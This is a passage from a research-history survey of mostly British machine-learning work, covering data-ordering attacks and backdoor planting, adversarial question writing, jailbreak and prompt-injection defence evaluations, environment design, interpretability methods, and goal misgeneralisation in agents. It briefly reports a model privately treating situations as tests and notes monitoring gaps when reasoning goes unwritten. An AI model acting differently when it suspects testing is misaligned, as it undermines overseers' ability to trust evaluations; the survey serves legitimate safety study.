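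A third attack left the data unchanged. Programmers usually train a network on small batches of examples in random order. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, studied an attacker who controls that order. If θ is the row of weights and η the size of each training step, then after N batches the weights are approximately

θ_end ≈ θ_start − η Σⱼ gⱼ + η² Σⱼ Σₖ₍ₖ<ⱼ₎ Hⱼgₖ

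Here gⱼ is the gradient for batch j, the direction in which its loss rises fastest, and Hⱼ describes how that gradient changes with the weights. The first sum is the same in any batch order, but the second depends on which batches came earlier, and the attack exploits this dependence.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on test data. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small pictures in 10 and 100 categories, and AG News is a collection of news articles. The ranges cover four ways of ordering the data.

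| Order of training data | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 91 | 76 | 91 |
| Whole batches reordered | 78–80 | 51–54 | 90–92 |
| Examples moved between batches | 26–31 | 18–31 | 57–89 |

The image classifiers were damaged more than the bottom row shows. Their scores in that row are their best, reached while the attacker was still observing the data. Afterwards, they did little better than guessing.

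An attacker could also carefully select genuine, correctly labelled training pictures to plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the network give a chosen answer whenever a certain mark appears. The backdoor worked on 91% of marked pictures when the attacker could inspect the model and 68% when they couldn't, compared with over 99% for doctored training data. With a different mark, it worked 34% of the time at best.

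This attacker must control the system that feeds data to the model, which is a lot to assume. Reordering whole batches also did much less harm when the attacker used fresh batches in every pass through the data, lowering accuracy by at most 3.2 percentage points. Still, large training runs depend on many storage and software components, and Shumailov and colleagues reasonably advised developers to check where their randomness comes from.

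The papers on wasted energy and data ordering fit best with the university papers, although Apple and Microsoft were among the funders of the work on energy. No author of either paper listed a company or an existential-risk centre as an affiliation. Two, Nicolas Papernot and Murat Erdogdu, listed the Vector Institute, a research institute in Toronto, as well as the University of Toronto.

### Questions written to beat a model

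At UCL, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) used people rather than programs to attack models. For *Beat the AI*, they paid online workers to write questions about short passages and highlight the answers in the text. A model then tried to answer each question. If its answer overlapped enough with the worker's, the worker tried again. The researchers kept only questions that the model got wrong.

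They ran this with three models, which were, from weakest to strongest, BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, and collected 12,000 questions against each. Workers beat BiDAF in 59% of attempts, BERT in 47% and RoBERTa in 44%. To check that the questions were fair, the researchers gave the test-set questions to three other people and discarded any that none of them could answer. The project cost about $27,000.

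The researchers then trained new copies of RoBERTa on 10,000 questions of each kind. The table gives these models' scores, out of 100, for overlap with the correct answer.

| Training questions | Ordinary test questions | Written to beat BiDAF | Written to beat BERT | Written to beat RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 |
| Written to beat BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 |
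| Written to beat BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 |
| Written to beat RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 |

Training on questions written to fool the much weaker BiDAF model helped almost as much on the hardest test as training on questions written to fool RoBERTa itself. Such questions therefore remain useful for training after the model they fooled is out of date. Training only on hard questions made the model worse at ordinary ones, but adding the full ordinary dataset prevented this. Even a model trained on all the questions scored only 52.7 on the hardest ones, compared with 73.7 for people.

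Some of the difficulty was specific to one trained network. BERT's set contained only questions it had answered incorrectly, but a copy retrained on the same data from a different random start got almost 20% of them exactly right. Bartolo and colleagues suggested using several models as opponents. All five authors listed only UCL as their affiliation, so this is a university paper, although Riedel also worked at Facebook AI Research.

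AI companies later used a similar process, called red-teaming, on large language models. People try to make a model misbehave, and developers can use the failures to test or retrain it. In both cases, people learn from the model's replies and adapt, which isn't possible with a fixed test. But the UCL workers asked legitimate questions with one right answer, so a computer could check whether the model had got it wrong. Red-teamers often look for dangerous or deceptive replies, and somebody has to judge whether a reply counts as a failure. Their attacks also needn't be subtle, and can run to several pages of argument.

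### Attacks on large language models since 2025

Large language models remain easy to attack. Researchers mostly study jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safety training, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested published defences with adaptive attacks, which are adjusted to each defence. Earlier tests had found almost no successful attacks against most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The researchers thought that evaluation had become worse than it was in adversarial machine learning a decade earlier, and that thorough evaluations should include human attackers.

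*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and found that size didn't predict robustness. The ranking also changed with the method used to judge whether an attack had succeeded. The leading models are far larger, so the result may not hold for them.

Some defences help. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) studied attacks on models that mark other systems' answers. Replacing one small model with a committee of seven cut the attackers' success rate from 73.8% to 19.3%, partly because different models had different weaknesses. Bartolo and colleagues had suggested using multiple opponents for much the same reason. In the 2026 study, however, producing adversarial inputs was much easier than detecting them.

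### Agents in unfamiliar environments

A model can also fail with no attacker present. An agent that has learned to solve one set of mazes may get stuck in a slightly different maze. Zero-shot generalisation is the ability to cope with a new environment without further training. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) formally defines the problem and classifies the benchmarks and methods for studying it. Robert Kirk led the survey, and Tim Rocktäschel and Edward Grefenstette of UCL advised him.

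UCL researchers also worked on choosing better training environments. *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) records the levels an agent has tried, such as particular mazes, and scores each by how much the agent could still learn from it. The agent returns most often to high-scoring levels, and sometimes to levels it hasn't visited recently so that their scores stay current. The method worked well, but at first no theory explained why.

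The theory came from the idea of regret. On a level θ, the regret of a policy π is the gap between the best possible result and its own:

regret(π, θ) = max V(π*, θ) − V(π, θ)

V is the expected total reward, and the maximum is over all policies π*. If the best policy earns 10 in a maze and the agent earns 4, the agent's regret is 6. If the maze has no exit, every policy earns nothing and the regret is zero. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021) explains that a designer who only tries to make the agent fail may build impossible levels that teach it nothing. Looking for high regret instead gives the designer no reason to build such levels.

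Suppose a robot must turn left or right without seeing where a prize is. In level A the prize is on the left and worth 10, and in level B it is on the right and worth 6. If training uses both levels equally often, the robot learns to always turn left, because that earns 5 on average and turning right earns 3. It then earns nothing in level B, which is a regret of 6. Turning left 62.5% of the time would give a regret of 3.75 in both levels, the lowest possible worst-case regret.

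A designer who seeks high regret can produce this result by using level A 37.5% of the time. Both directions then earn the robot 3.75 on average, so it can't gain by changing its policy. If the robot turns left 62.5% of the time, the designer can't gain by changing the mix of levels either. This is a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone.

The argument works for any set of levels. Let R be the agent's average regret at equilibrium. The agent's regret can't exceed R on any level, because the designer would then switch to that level. If another policy had a worst-case regret below R, its average regret on the designer's levels would also be below R, and the agent would switch to it. So no policy has a lower worst-case regret than the agent's.

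In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) applied this reasoning to prioritised level replay. The original method trained partly on new random levels, which could pull the agent away from the safest policy. If a share p of training uses levels chosen for high regret, the worst-case regret at equilibrium is within 2(1 − p)B of the lowest possible, where B is the range of possible results. With p = 0.9, that margin is a fifth of the range. They therefore used new levels only for scoring and trained only on replayed ones, which gave a stronger guarantee even though the agent trained on less data.

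They trained agents on generated mazes and tracks, then tested them on mazes designed by people and on Formula 1 tracks. The new method did better than both the original and PAIRED, an earlier method that estimates regret by comparing two agents. PAIRED often produced simple racetracks that favoured one of its agents.

Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel listed both UCL and Facebook AI Research on this paper, and Jakob Foerster listed only Facebook, so it is joint work. No author listed DeepMind.

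The guarantee holds only if training reaches an equilibrium, which it may never do. It also requires the true regret, which can't be calculated on a new level because nobody knows the best possible result there. One of the estimates Jiang and colleagues used compares the agent's expected result with its best result so far on that level. If the agent has never solved a difficult level, its estimated regret can be low even though it has much to learn there.

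*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) points out that minimising the worst-case regret can leave avoidable regret on other levels, even when regret is calculated exactly. Once the worst-case regret is as low as possible, the method guarantees only that regret on other levels will not exceed it. In the example above, the robot could have a regret of 3 on a third level where a perfect result was possible, and the designer would have no reason to use that level. The paper proposes repeating the process on the levels that training has neglected.

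Prioritised level replay has been influential in its field, and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes it as widely adopted and extended. Researchers have also applied minimax regret to agents that learn the wrong goal. But the minimax regret guarantee covers only levels that the designer can generate, so training on generated mazes would not prepare a robot for a busy street.

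## What did British work on explaining models achieve?

A test can show that a model fails without showing why. Before 2023, some British researchers tried to explain individual model decisions to the people affected by them. Others examined the numbers inside a network to find what information it held, and others trained models to produce explanations in words.

### Counterfactual explanations

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed explaining a model's decision by telling the person affected what would have changed it. For example, if a bank's network refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000, they might learn that the bank would have lent to them on an income of £45,000. Showing them the network's weights would not explain the refusal, but they can use this counterfactual explanation without understanding the network.

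Let x be the applicant's details, f the trained model and y′ the score needed for a loan. The method looks for changed details x′ that minimise

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the required score, and the second penalises large changes. A program finds the best x′, then increases λ and searches again until the score is close enough to the required score. To measure distance, Wachter and colleagues divided the change in each detail by how much that detail typically varies between people, then added the results.

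Suppose a bank takes an applicant's income, subtracts one and a half times their debts, both in thousands of pounds, and lends to anyone who scores at least 30. Someone who earns £30,000 and owes £10,000 scores 15. Suppose also that incomes typically vary by £7,500 and debts by £5,000. If the search changes only income, it stops at about £38,300 when λ is 0.01, because the penalty for falling short of 30 is small. When λ is 1 it reaches about £44,930, and larger values bring it as close to £45,000 as we like.

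That answer is at a distance of 15/7.5 = 2. Paying off the whole debt would also raise the score to 30, at a distance of 10/5 = 2. Earning £7,500 more and repaying £5,000 is the same distance away, and so are countless other combinations. The formula ranks them all equally, although the applicant may be able to repay a debt but have no hope of a 50% pay rise. Wachter and colleagues suggested offering several different counterfactuals, which helps, but somebody still has to choose which ones to offer.

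They tested the method on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. With a plain squared distance, some explanations were absurd, such as one that required an earlier grade average of −1.6. The weighted distance gave sensible explanations that usually changed only the exam score. Among five example students, the explanations for both Black students changed their race to white as well as changing their exam score, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. The explanations for the three white students left race unchanged, so an explanation that doesn't mention race is no evidence that race didn't matter.

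The search for a counterfactual is almost the same as the search for an adversarial example. In a photograph, it may therefore find a change that nobody can see, which explains nothing to a person. A useful counterfactual has to be realistic as well as close to the original input. Wachter and colleagues thought the method needed more research before anyone could rely on it for images.

### Who used the explanations

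*Transparency: Motivations and Challenges* (2019), by Adrian Weller of Cambridge, reviewed settings where openness might do harm, particularly when the people involved have conflicting interests. The bank in the example has such a conflict, since it could pick the counterfactual least likely to provoke a complaint.

Weller also helped study how organisations used explanations in practice. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) drew on interviews with about 50 people at about 30 organisations. Roughly 20 were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools, and the rest described how their organisations had used them. Most of the explanations went to the models' own engineers, who used them to find faults. Few reached the people affected by the models' decisions.

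One company, for example, had trained a network to detect raised cheeks and found that it relied on the mouth, because people usually raise their cheeks when they smile. An insurer wanted to show customers which past drivers had most influenced their premiums, but the calculation was too slow and kept picking out drivers unlike anybody else. Only one of the deployments Bhatt and colleagues described used counterfactuals. It flagged errors in applications for Medicare, the American public health insurance scheme, and suggested corrections.

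Most of the organisations that already used explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose staff co-wrote the paper. These organisations were probably more interested in explanations than the average company, so the gap elsewhere may have been wider. The result was disappointing for anyone who wanted explanations to protect the public, but better for safety, because an engineer who notices that a cheek detector is responding to the mouth can fix it before anyone relies on it. The paper also had authors from universities, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, IBM and Baidu.

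### Explaining doubt and correcting concepts

In *Getting a CLUE*, Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) adapted counterfactuals to explain why a model is uncertain about an input, which an uncertainty estimate alone doesn't show. Their method, CLUE, looks for the smallest realistic change to the input that would make the model confident. If a scrawled digit could be a 4 or a 9, CLUE might close the loop at the top, which would show that the gap caused the model's uncertainty.

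To keep the changes realistic, the Cambridge group used a second network that turns a short list of numbers z into a plausible input x(z). CLUE starts from the z that best reproduces the original input x₀, then adjusts z to minimise

H(x(z)) + d(x(z), x₀)

where H is the model's uncertainty. Because the search runs over z instead of over raw pixels, it is much less likely to end at an adversarial example.

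The group tested CLUE on machine learning graduate students, ten for each version of a survey. In each question, participants saw one case where the model was uncertain and a similar one where it was confident, then predicted whether it would be confident about a third. They were right 82% of the time when CLUE had generated the confident case, and 62% both when a person had chosen it and when it was a random example. They scored 53%, little better than guessing, with a simpler method that changes the input in whichever direction reduces uncertainty fastest.

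These are large differences for such a small study, but the participants were specialists, and being able to predict a model's confidence doesn't mean someone will make better decisions with its help. CLUE also depends on its second network. When that network was too simple, the explanations included changes that reflected details it couldn't reproduce rather than the model's uncertainty. Many counterfactuals can again fit equally well, and a follow-up, *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021), generated a varied set for each input.

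Another Cambridge project built the explanation into the model. In a concept bottleneck model, one part of the network estimates concepts that people have named, such as a bird's colour and size, and another part uses only those estimates to predict the species. An expert who notices that the estimated size is wrong can correct it, which may change the prediction from "crow" to "raven". But the model is less accurate if the list of concepts omits something important. Adding unlabelled units restores accuracy but makes the expert's corrections less effective.

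Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, gave each concept two lists of numbers, c⁺ for when it is present and c⁻ for when it is absent. If the model puts the probability of the concept at p, it passes on the mixture

p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻

If the model gives a probability p of 0.1 that a bird is large, but an expert can see that it is, the expert can set p to 1. This replaces a mixture of mostly c⁻ (not large) with pure c⁺ (large). During training, the program makes such corrections at random so that the rest of the network learns to respond to them. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues reported that their models were at least as accurate as ordinary networks, and that corrections helped more than in standard concept models.

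The extra accuracy can make the explanations less complete. In one test, they sorted photographs of celebrities into 256 classes using only six named concepts. Six yes-or-no answers have just 64 combinations, so they can't distinguish 256 classes. A model that does better than this limit must be using details in c⁺ and c⁻ that the concepts' names don't describe, and a person who reads only the names will miss them. The approach also needs people to list and label the concepts in advance, which is feasible for birds but hard to imagine for a general-purpose language model. One author listed an affiliation with the company Babylon Health, so this too is joint work.

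### Probing and editing at Edinburgh

Language researchers often look for information inside a network by training a probe, a small classifier that reads the network's internal numbers. If a probe can tell nouns from verbs using those numbers, the network seems to have encoded the difference. But a probe can also learn a lot by itself. *EigenNoise* (2022) explains that probes sometimes do about as well on random numbers as on those from a trained network.

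Elena Voita and Ivan Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposed measuring how difficult it is to train a probe to predict labels, as well as how accurate its predictions are. The measure is the length of the message needed to send someone the correct labels for a list of words when they already have the network's internal numbers for those words. The message is short if the labels follow an obvious pattern in those numbers. One way to calculate its length adds the same two quantities as Gal and Ghahramani's dropout argument, the misfit to the data and a KL divergence. Another, called online coding, has the probe predict each label before learning from it. A label to which the probe gave probability p adds −log₂ p bits to the message.

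Suppose there are 1,000 words, half of them nouns and half verbs. With numbers from network A, the probe guesses for the first 100 words, at 1 bit each, and then gives the right label a probability of 0.95, at 0.074 bits each, for a total of about 167 bits. With numbers from network B, it reaches that probability only after 600 words, for a total of about 630 bits. The finished probes would be equally accurate when tested, but the difference between nouns and verbs was much easier to find in network A.

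Voita and Titov found that description length gave more informative and more stable results than standard probes. Researchers still use it, for instance in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). But even a very short description length shows only that the network contains the information being tested for, which it might never use.

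One way to find out what a network uses is to change it and see what happens. De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, did this while trying to correct models' mistakes without retraining them. Suppose a fact-checking model accepts the claim that Nepal borders France. Ordinary training on the correction would move the weights against the gradient ∇, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. That would make the right answer more likely, but it could also disturb unrelated facts. De Cao and colleagues trained a second network, the editor, to choose a more careful change. Given the claim, the wrong answer and the right one, it turns a table of weights W into

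W − α(m ⊙ ∇) + b

Here m sets how much of that move each weight makes, ⊙ multiplies the two tables entry by entry, α scales the result and b adds a further adjustment. The editor learned from practice edits, with a constraint to keep the model's other answers the same. It worked on two language models, one for checking facts and one for answering questions. The changes tended to fall on a small part of the network, so De Cao and colleagues suggested that the editor could also serve as a probe for where to intervene to change a fact.

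The Edinburgh editor is the clearest case of British interpretability work anticipating a later field. It wasn't the first work on editing, since *How Do Large Language Models Capture the Ever-changing World Knowledge?* (2023) lists a 2020 paper before it, but others soon built on it. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021) reused its test data and compared a new editor with it. The Edinburgh editor did poorly on one new task, perhaps because it greatly restricted the form of its edits to keep them manageable for large weight matrices. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) discusses it as an earlier approach to the same problem.

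Later methods often edited models differently. ROME, which *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes, first finds the layer that matters most for recalling a fact and then changes the weights there. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) still used a trained editor on Llama-2-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, but the editor replaced numbers the model computed as it ran and left the weights unchanged.

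A model that changes its answer may still hold the old knowledge. Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined methods meant to make models forget hazardous information about cybersecurity in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, and most of the methods appeared to hide the information instead of removing it. This matters more for safety than it would when correcting a fact about a border, because someone may be able to recover the hidden information.

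### Explanations in a model's own words

In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) created data for training language models to explain their answers in words. They started with about 570,000 pairs of sentences, each labelled by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Paid workers highlighted the words that justified each label and then wrote an explanation. For "A dog runs through the snow" and "An animal is outdoors", a worker might write that a dog is an animal and that snow is usually outdoors. Camburu and colleagues then trained models to produce such explanations along with their answers.

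A model's explanations were hard to judge because people can explain the same thing in many ways. According to *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023), automatic scoring was unreliable, so researchers usually compared 50 to 100 of the model's explanations by hand with the ones people had written.

That comparison can show that an explanation is sensible, but not that it is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. A model might label a pair as a contradiction only because the second sentence contains "not", and still write a sound explanation because it has learned what people write in such cases. Training on human explanations rewards this imitation. *NILE* (2020) used the same data to try to produce faithful explanations. The Oxford project anticipated models that write out their reasoning and exposed the problem of checking that reasoning, but it did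 not provide a test of faithfulness.

### Reverse-engineering the network

From 2020, a different programme grew up, mainly in American companies and among independent researchers, that tried to work out the calculation inside a network. The blogger testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, quotes a 2021 definition by Elhage and colleagues that compares this work to turning a compiled program back into code that people can read. Researchers look for circuits, which are groups of connected units that do a recognisable job. For example, a circuit might combine units that respond to wheels and windows into a unit that responds to cars.

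A complete account of a model's circuits would be attractive for safety because it could reveal something nobody thought to look for. It would not require a list of concepts, as a concept model does, or labelled examples of deception, as a probe for deception does.

British universities played little part in research on explaining models. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the field, and most of its authors worked at companies, non-profit organisations or American universities. One, Nandi Schoots, listed King's College London and Imperial. Two others listed Google DeepMind, so Britain's AI industry did some of this work.

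The programme has since become less ambitious at two of its main centres. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind announced a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where they could measure progress directly. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand networks' mechanisms fully. The team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models and investigating why they misbehave.

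Some researchers have become more optimistic about the original goal. One obstacle was that many units seemed to do several unrelated jobs, such as one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread this evidence and that people can now understand most units, even in models with trillions of parameters. A companion study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that units in language models could be described concisely and behaved predictably. Shone and Dunlap's results are more mixed. Individual units detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Those classifiers are closely related to the probes that Voita and Titov were trying to improve.

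Lindsey's reasons for the change at Anthropic are also relevant to the problem that e-SNLI exposed. Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before answering, but newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. If that continues, even an honest written account will leave out more of the model's reasoning.

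In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe the model's internal numbers in text and another to reconstruct the numbers from that text alone. The training rewarded accurate reconstruction, whereas e-SNLI's models learned to imitate explanations written by people. In checks on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method found signs in the internal numbers that the model was sometimes treating a situation as a test without saying so. This training doesn't directly reward true descriptions either, because any text that allows a good reconstruction scores well, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

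## What did David Krueger's Cambridge lab do, and what did it show about learned goals?

David Krueger's group at Cambridge studied how models can learn goals that nobody intended, and Krueger co-wrote the paper that first demonstrated this in trained agents. Tools for explaining a model would be especially valuable if it had learned such a goal.

### A new lab for alignment

Krueger studied in Montreal with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and joined Cambridge's Computational and Biological Learning Lab in 2021. He already believed that AI could cause human extinction. He later told Canadian parliamentarians that he had hoped to find experts with good reasons not to worry, but that hardly anyone was thinking about the question. He said the subject was taboo for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. His Cambridge page listed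 interests including reward modelling, the alignment of large general-purpose models, the theory of how networks generalise, and preventing the deployment of harmful systems.

His start-up money came largely from donors who shared this concern. In its grant report *May 2021* (2021), the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund linked to the effective altruism movement, listed $200,000 for researchers and computing at the new lab. It expected to get up to $120,000 back under a cost-sharing agreement with the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, then put up $1 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021). Open Philanthropy, another funder concerned with risks from advanced AI, recommended $250,000 over four years. If all three grants went ahead, they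 totalled between $1.33 million and $1.45 million, depending on whether Tallinn's million included the repayment.

Adam Gleave, who assessed the application for the Long-Term Future Fund, thought that only one academic lab in the world, at Berkeley, had a critical mass of people working on technical AI safety. Many students who cared about the subject ended up in labs that worked on something else. Gleave estimated that graduates of a specialist lab would save six months to a year of catching up on the literature and clarifying their ideas. He also hoped that a lab at Cambridge would attract researchers with no connection to effective altruism, though he would have been more excited by one at Stanford or MIT. The money was particularly useful because overseas students in Britain had few other sources of funding and Krueger had received his job offer after many of that year's deadlines.

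### How the project began

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) began as a project outside the lab, at AI Safety Camp, a programme where people try out safety research in teams. *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp* lists Jack Koch, James Le and Jacob Pfau as one team, with Lauro Langosco as an external collaborator. Koch and Langosco had each thought of the project independently. They described the results on the forum LessWrong in June 2021, in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021).

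Krueger joined after the first version of the paper. He proposed its formal definition and one of the maze experiments, and did much of the writing. The lab therefore deserves credit for making the idea more precise, but not for the original experiments.

The paper is also hard to classify by affiliation. Langosco and Krueger listed Cambridge, Pfau listed Edinburgh, Lee Sharkey listed Tübingen in Germany, and Koch listed no affiliation. Laurent Orseau of DeepMind joined too late to appear on the official conference submission, but he is an author of the public version, so that version is joint work with DeepMind.

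### Skilful agents with the wrong goal

An agent can fail in a new environment because it gets stuck or acts at random. Langosco and colleagues called this a failure of capability generalisation. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent still acts skilfully but earns little reward, because its actions serve some other goal. They thought goal misgeneralisation could be more dangerous, since a skilful agent can cause much worse outcomes than an incompetent one.

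To define "serving a goal", they compared two explanations of the path τ that a policy takes through an environment. Under one, the policy is an agent pursuing some reward R. Under the other, it is a "device" that follows a fixed rule d without any goal. Nobody knows which reward or rule to consider, so the definition averages over all of them:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over rewards R

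p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over rules d

Here η is the prior probability of each reward or rule. A policy shows goal misgeneralisation if it earns low reward in the new environment and p_agent(τ) is greater than p_device(τ) on average.

Suppose a policy in a maze of 100 squares takes 20 moves straight to one corner. If the policy has a goal, and each square is equally likely to be that goal, there is a 1 in 100 chance that the goal is this corner. If an agent with that goal would certainly take this route, p_agent is at least 0.01. A device whose rule picks one of four moves at random for each square would produce the same 20 moves with a probability of 1/4²⁰, or about one in a trillion, so a goal explains the path far better. If the policy had wandered back and forth, no goal would have predicted its path well, and the device might have been the better explanation.

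Orseau tested the definition in a small grid. One policy reliably went to the place where the goal had been during training, and the calculation gave a 99.99% probability that it was an agent. Another policy had memorised a route and moved at random when it started from a different square, and the calculation gave it a probability of about 7%. But the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments, and it is hard to choose sensible starting probabilities for every possible goal. For the main experiments, Langosco and colleagues instead proposed a plausible goal for each agent based on its behaviour.

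Langosco and colleagues set out two conditions that goal misgeneralisation requires, and thought both were common. Training must be varied enough to produce real skill, and some proxy goal must correlate with the intended one during training but not afterwards. Even when both conditions hold, whether an agent learns the proxy depends mostly on which solutions its network and training method favour, though the researchers expected proxies to be easier to learn. Similarly, evolution selects for having descendants, but people mostly pursue things like food and love, which used to correlate with having descendants and are easier to pursue.

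### Four games

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on modified versions of simple video games with randomly generated levels. The rewards were correct throughout, and only the layout or the objects changed between training and testing.

| Game | Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin in a random place | Usually ran to the end and ignored the coin |
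| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a line | Yellow line as the goal | Yellow gem and red line | Usually went to the gem |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

In CoinRun, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, so it hadn't lost its skill. In the maze with a line, it chose the yellow gem over the red line in 89% of 102 tests, excluding those where it had to cross the line to reach the gem. Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the designer wanted, because training never showed whether colour or shape mattered.

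The keys and chests experiment produced a mistake closer to what one might expect in a complicated job. The agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Collecting every key made sense in training, when keys were scarce, but the agent kept doing it in the test, where half of the keys were useless. It sometimes spent the rest of a game trying to reach a corner of the screen where the game displayed pictures of the keys it already held.

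The agents scored badly on a correct reward, so this is not reward hacking. Krueger also worked on reward hacking in 2022, co-writing a theorem about when an imperfect reward is safe to optimise.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more randomness reduced it further. Agents trained without any such levels still reached the coin more often than they reached an invisible one by accident, so they had not learned to ignore it completely. In the maze that Krueger proposed, the cheese could appear anywhere within a region around the corner during training. The agents improved as this region grew, but they continued to rely on location until the region was quite large.

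Langosco and colleagues also examined the two components of the training method, an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that estimates how much reward will follow. The critic gave high values to the end of a CoinRun level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. Its estimate was highest just before the final wall. The researchers then made that wall passable. If the actor had learned what the critic valued, it should have stopped there, but it went straight through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The actor had learned to move right instead, so even a perfect critic might not be enough to give it the right goal.

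### Can behaviour show which goal an agent learned?

Many goals can produce the same behaviour. An agent that runs to the end of a level might be trying to move right, reach a wall or get as far as possible from where it started. Watching it in one new environment isn't enough to tell which description is right, or whether anything inside the agent should be called a goal.

Langosco and colleagues accepted that other goals might explain what they saw, but argued that for their purposes it was enough that some plausible proxy did. They also tested one alternative, using a passable wall, and found that "move right" fitted the actor better than "move to the wall". Their argument works well for deciding whether the agent was pursuing the coin. It is less helpful for predicting what the agent will do next, because each wrong description of its goal leads to different predictions.

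The preference for yellow shows how easy it is to misdescribe a learned goal. For *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Ramanauskas and Şimşek at the University of Bath trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze. They had noticed that shrinking the original images for the agent made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth. When they removed this difference, the first agent they trained still preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

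They then trained 100 agents to find a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the training levels. Most preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to a yellow gem. The agents received colours as separate red, green and blue values, in which yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent that had learned to find the line by its green values could therefore follow a green line too. The apparent choice of colour over shape was largely an arbitrary choice between red and green, which could change with the seed.

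Agents' preferences between red and green lines accounted for only 56% of the variation in how they chose between the gem and the red line. Among 512 agents trained to find a white line, the researchers also found a few with unique habits, including the only highly capable agent that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A conclusion about one trained model may not apply to another that differs only in its random seed.

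Researchers at Cambridge have since tried to predict such preferences from an agent's training history. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find one coloured shape in a maze, or two in sequence. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects and used some of its choices to give every object a score. For about 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often, so its preferences were fairly consistent, although nothing in training had required this.

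In these mazes, shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of the 2022 result. Goals from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, so an agent's latest task did not fully predict what it would pursue. Brown and Young built a simple mathematical model that predicted these effects well. They were interested partly because companies train the most capable language models in several stages, but their own experiments used small agents in mazes.

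### DeepMind's examples and language models

Rohin Shah of DeepMind had suggested the name "goal misgeneralisation" to Langosco and colleagues. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues extended the idea to any system that learns. Under their definition, goal misgeneralisation occurs when a model could carry out the intended task in the new setting, perhaps after a little extra training, but its behaviour fits a different task. The definition excludes cases where the model lacks the skill, and it doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally.

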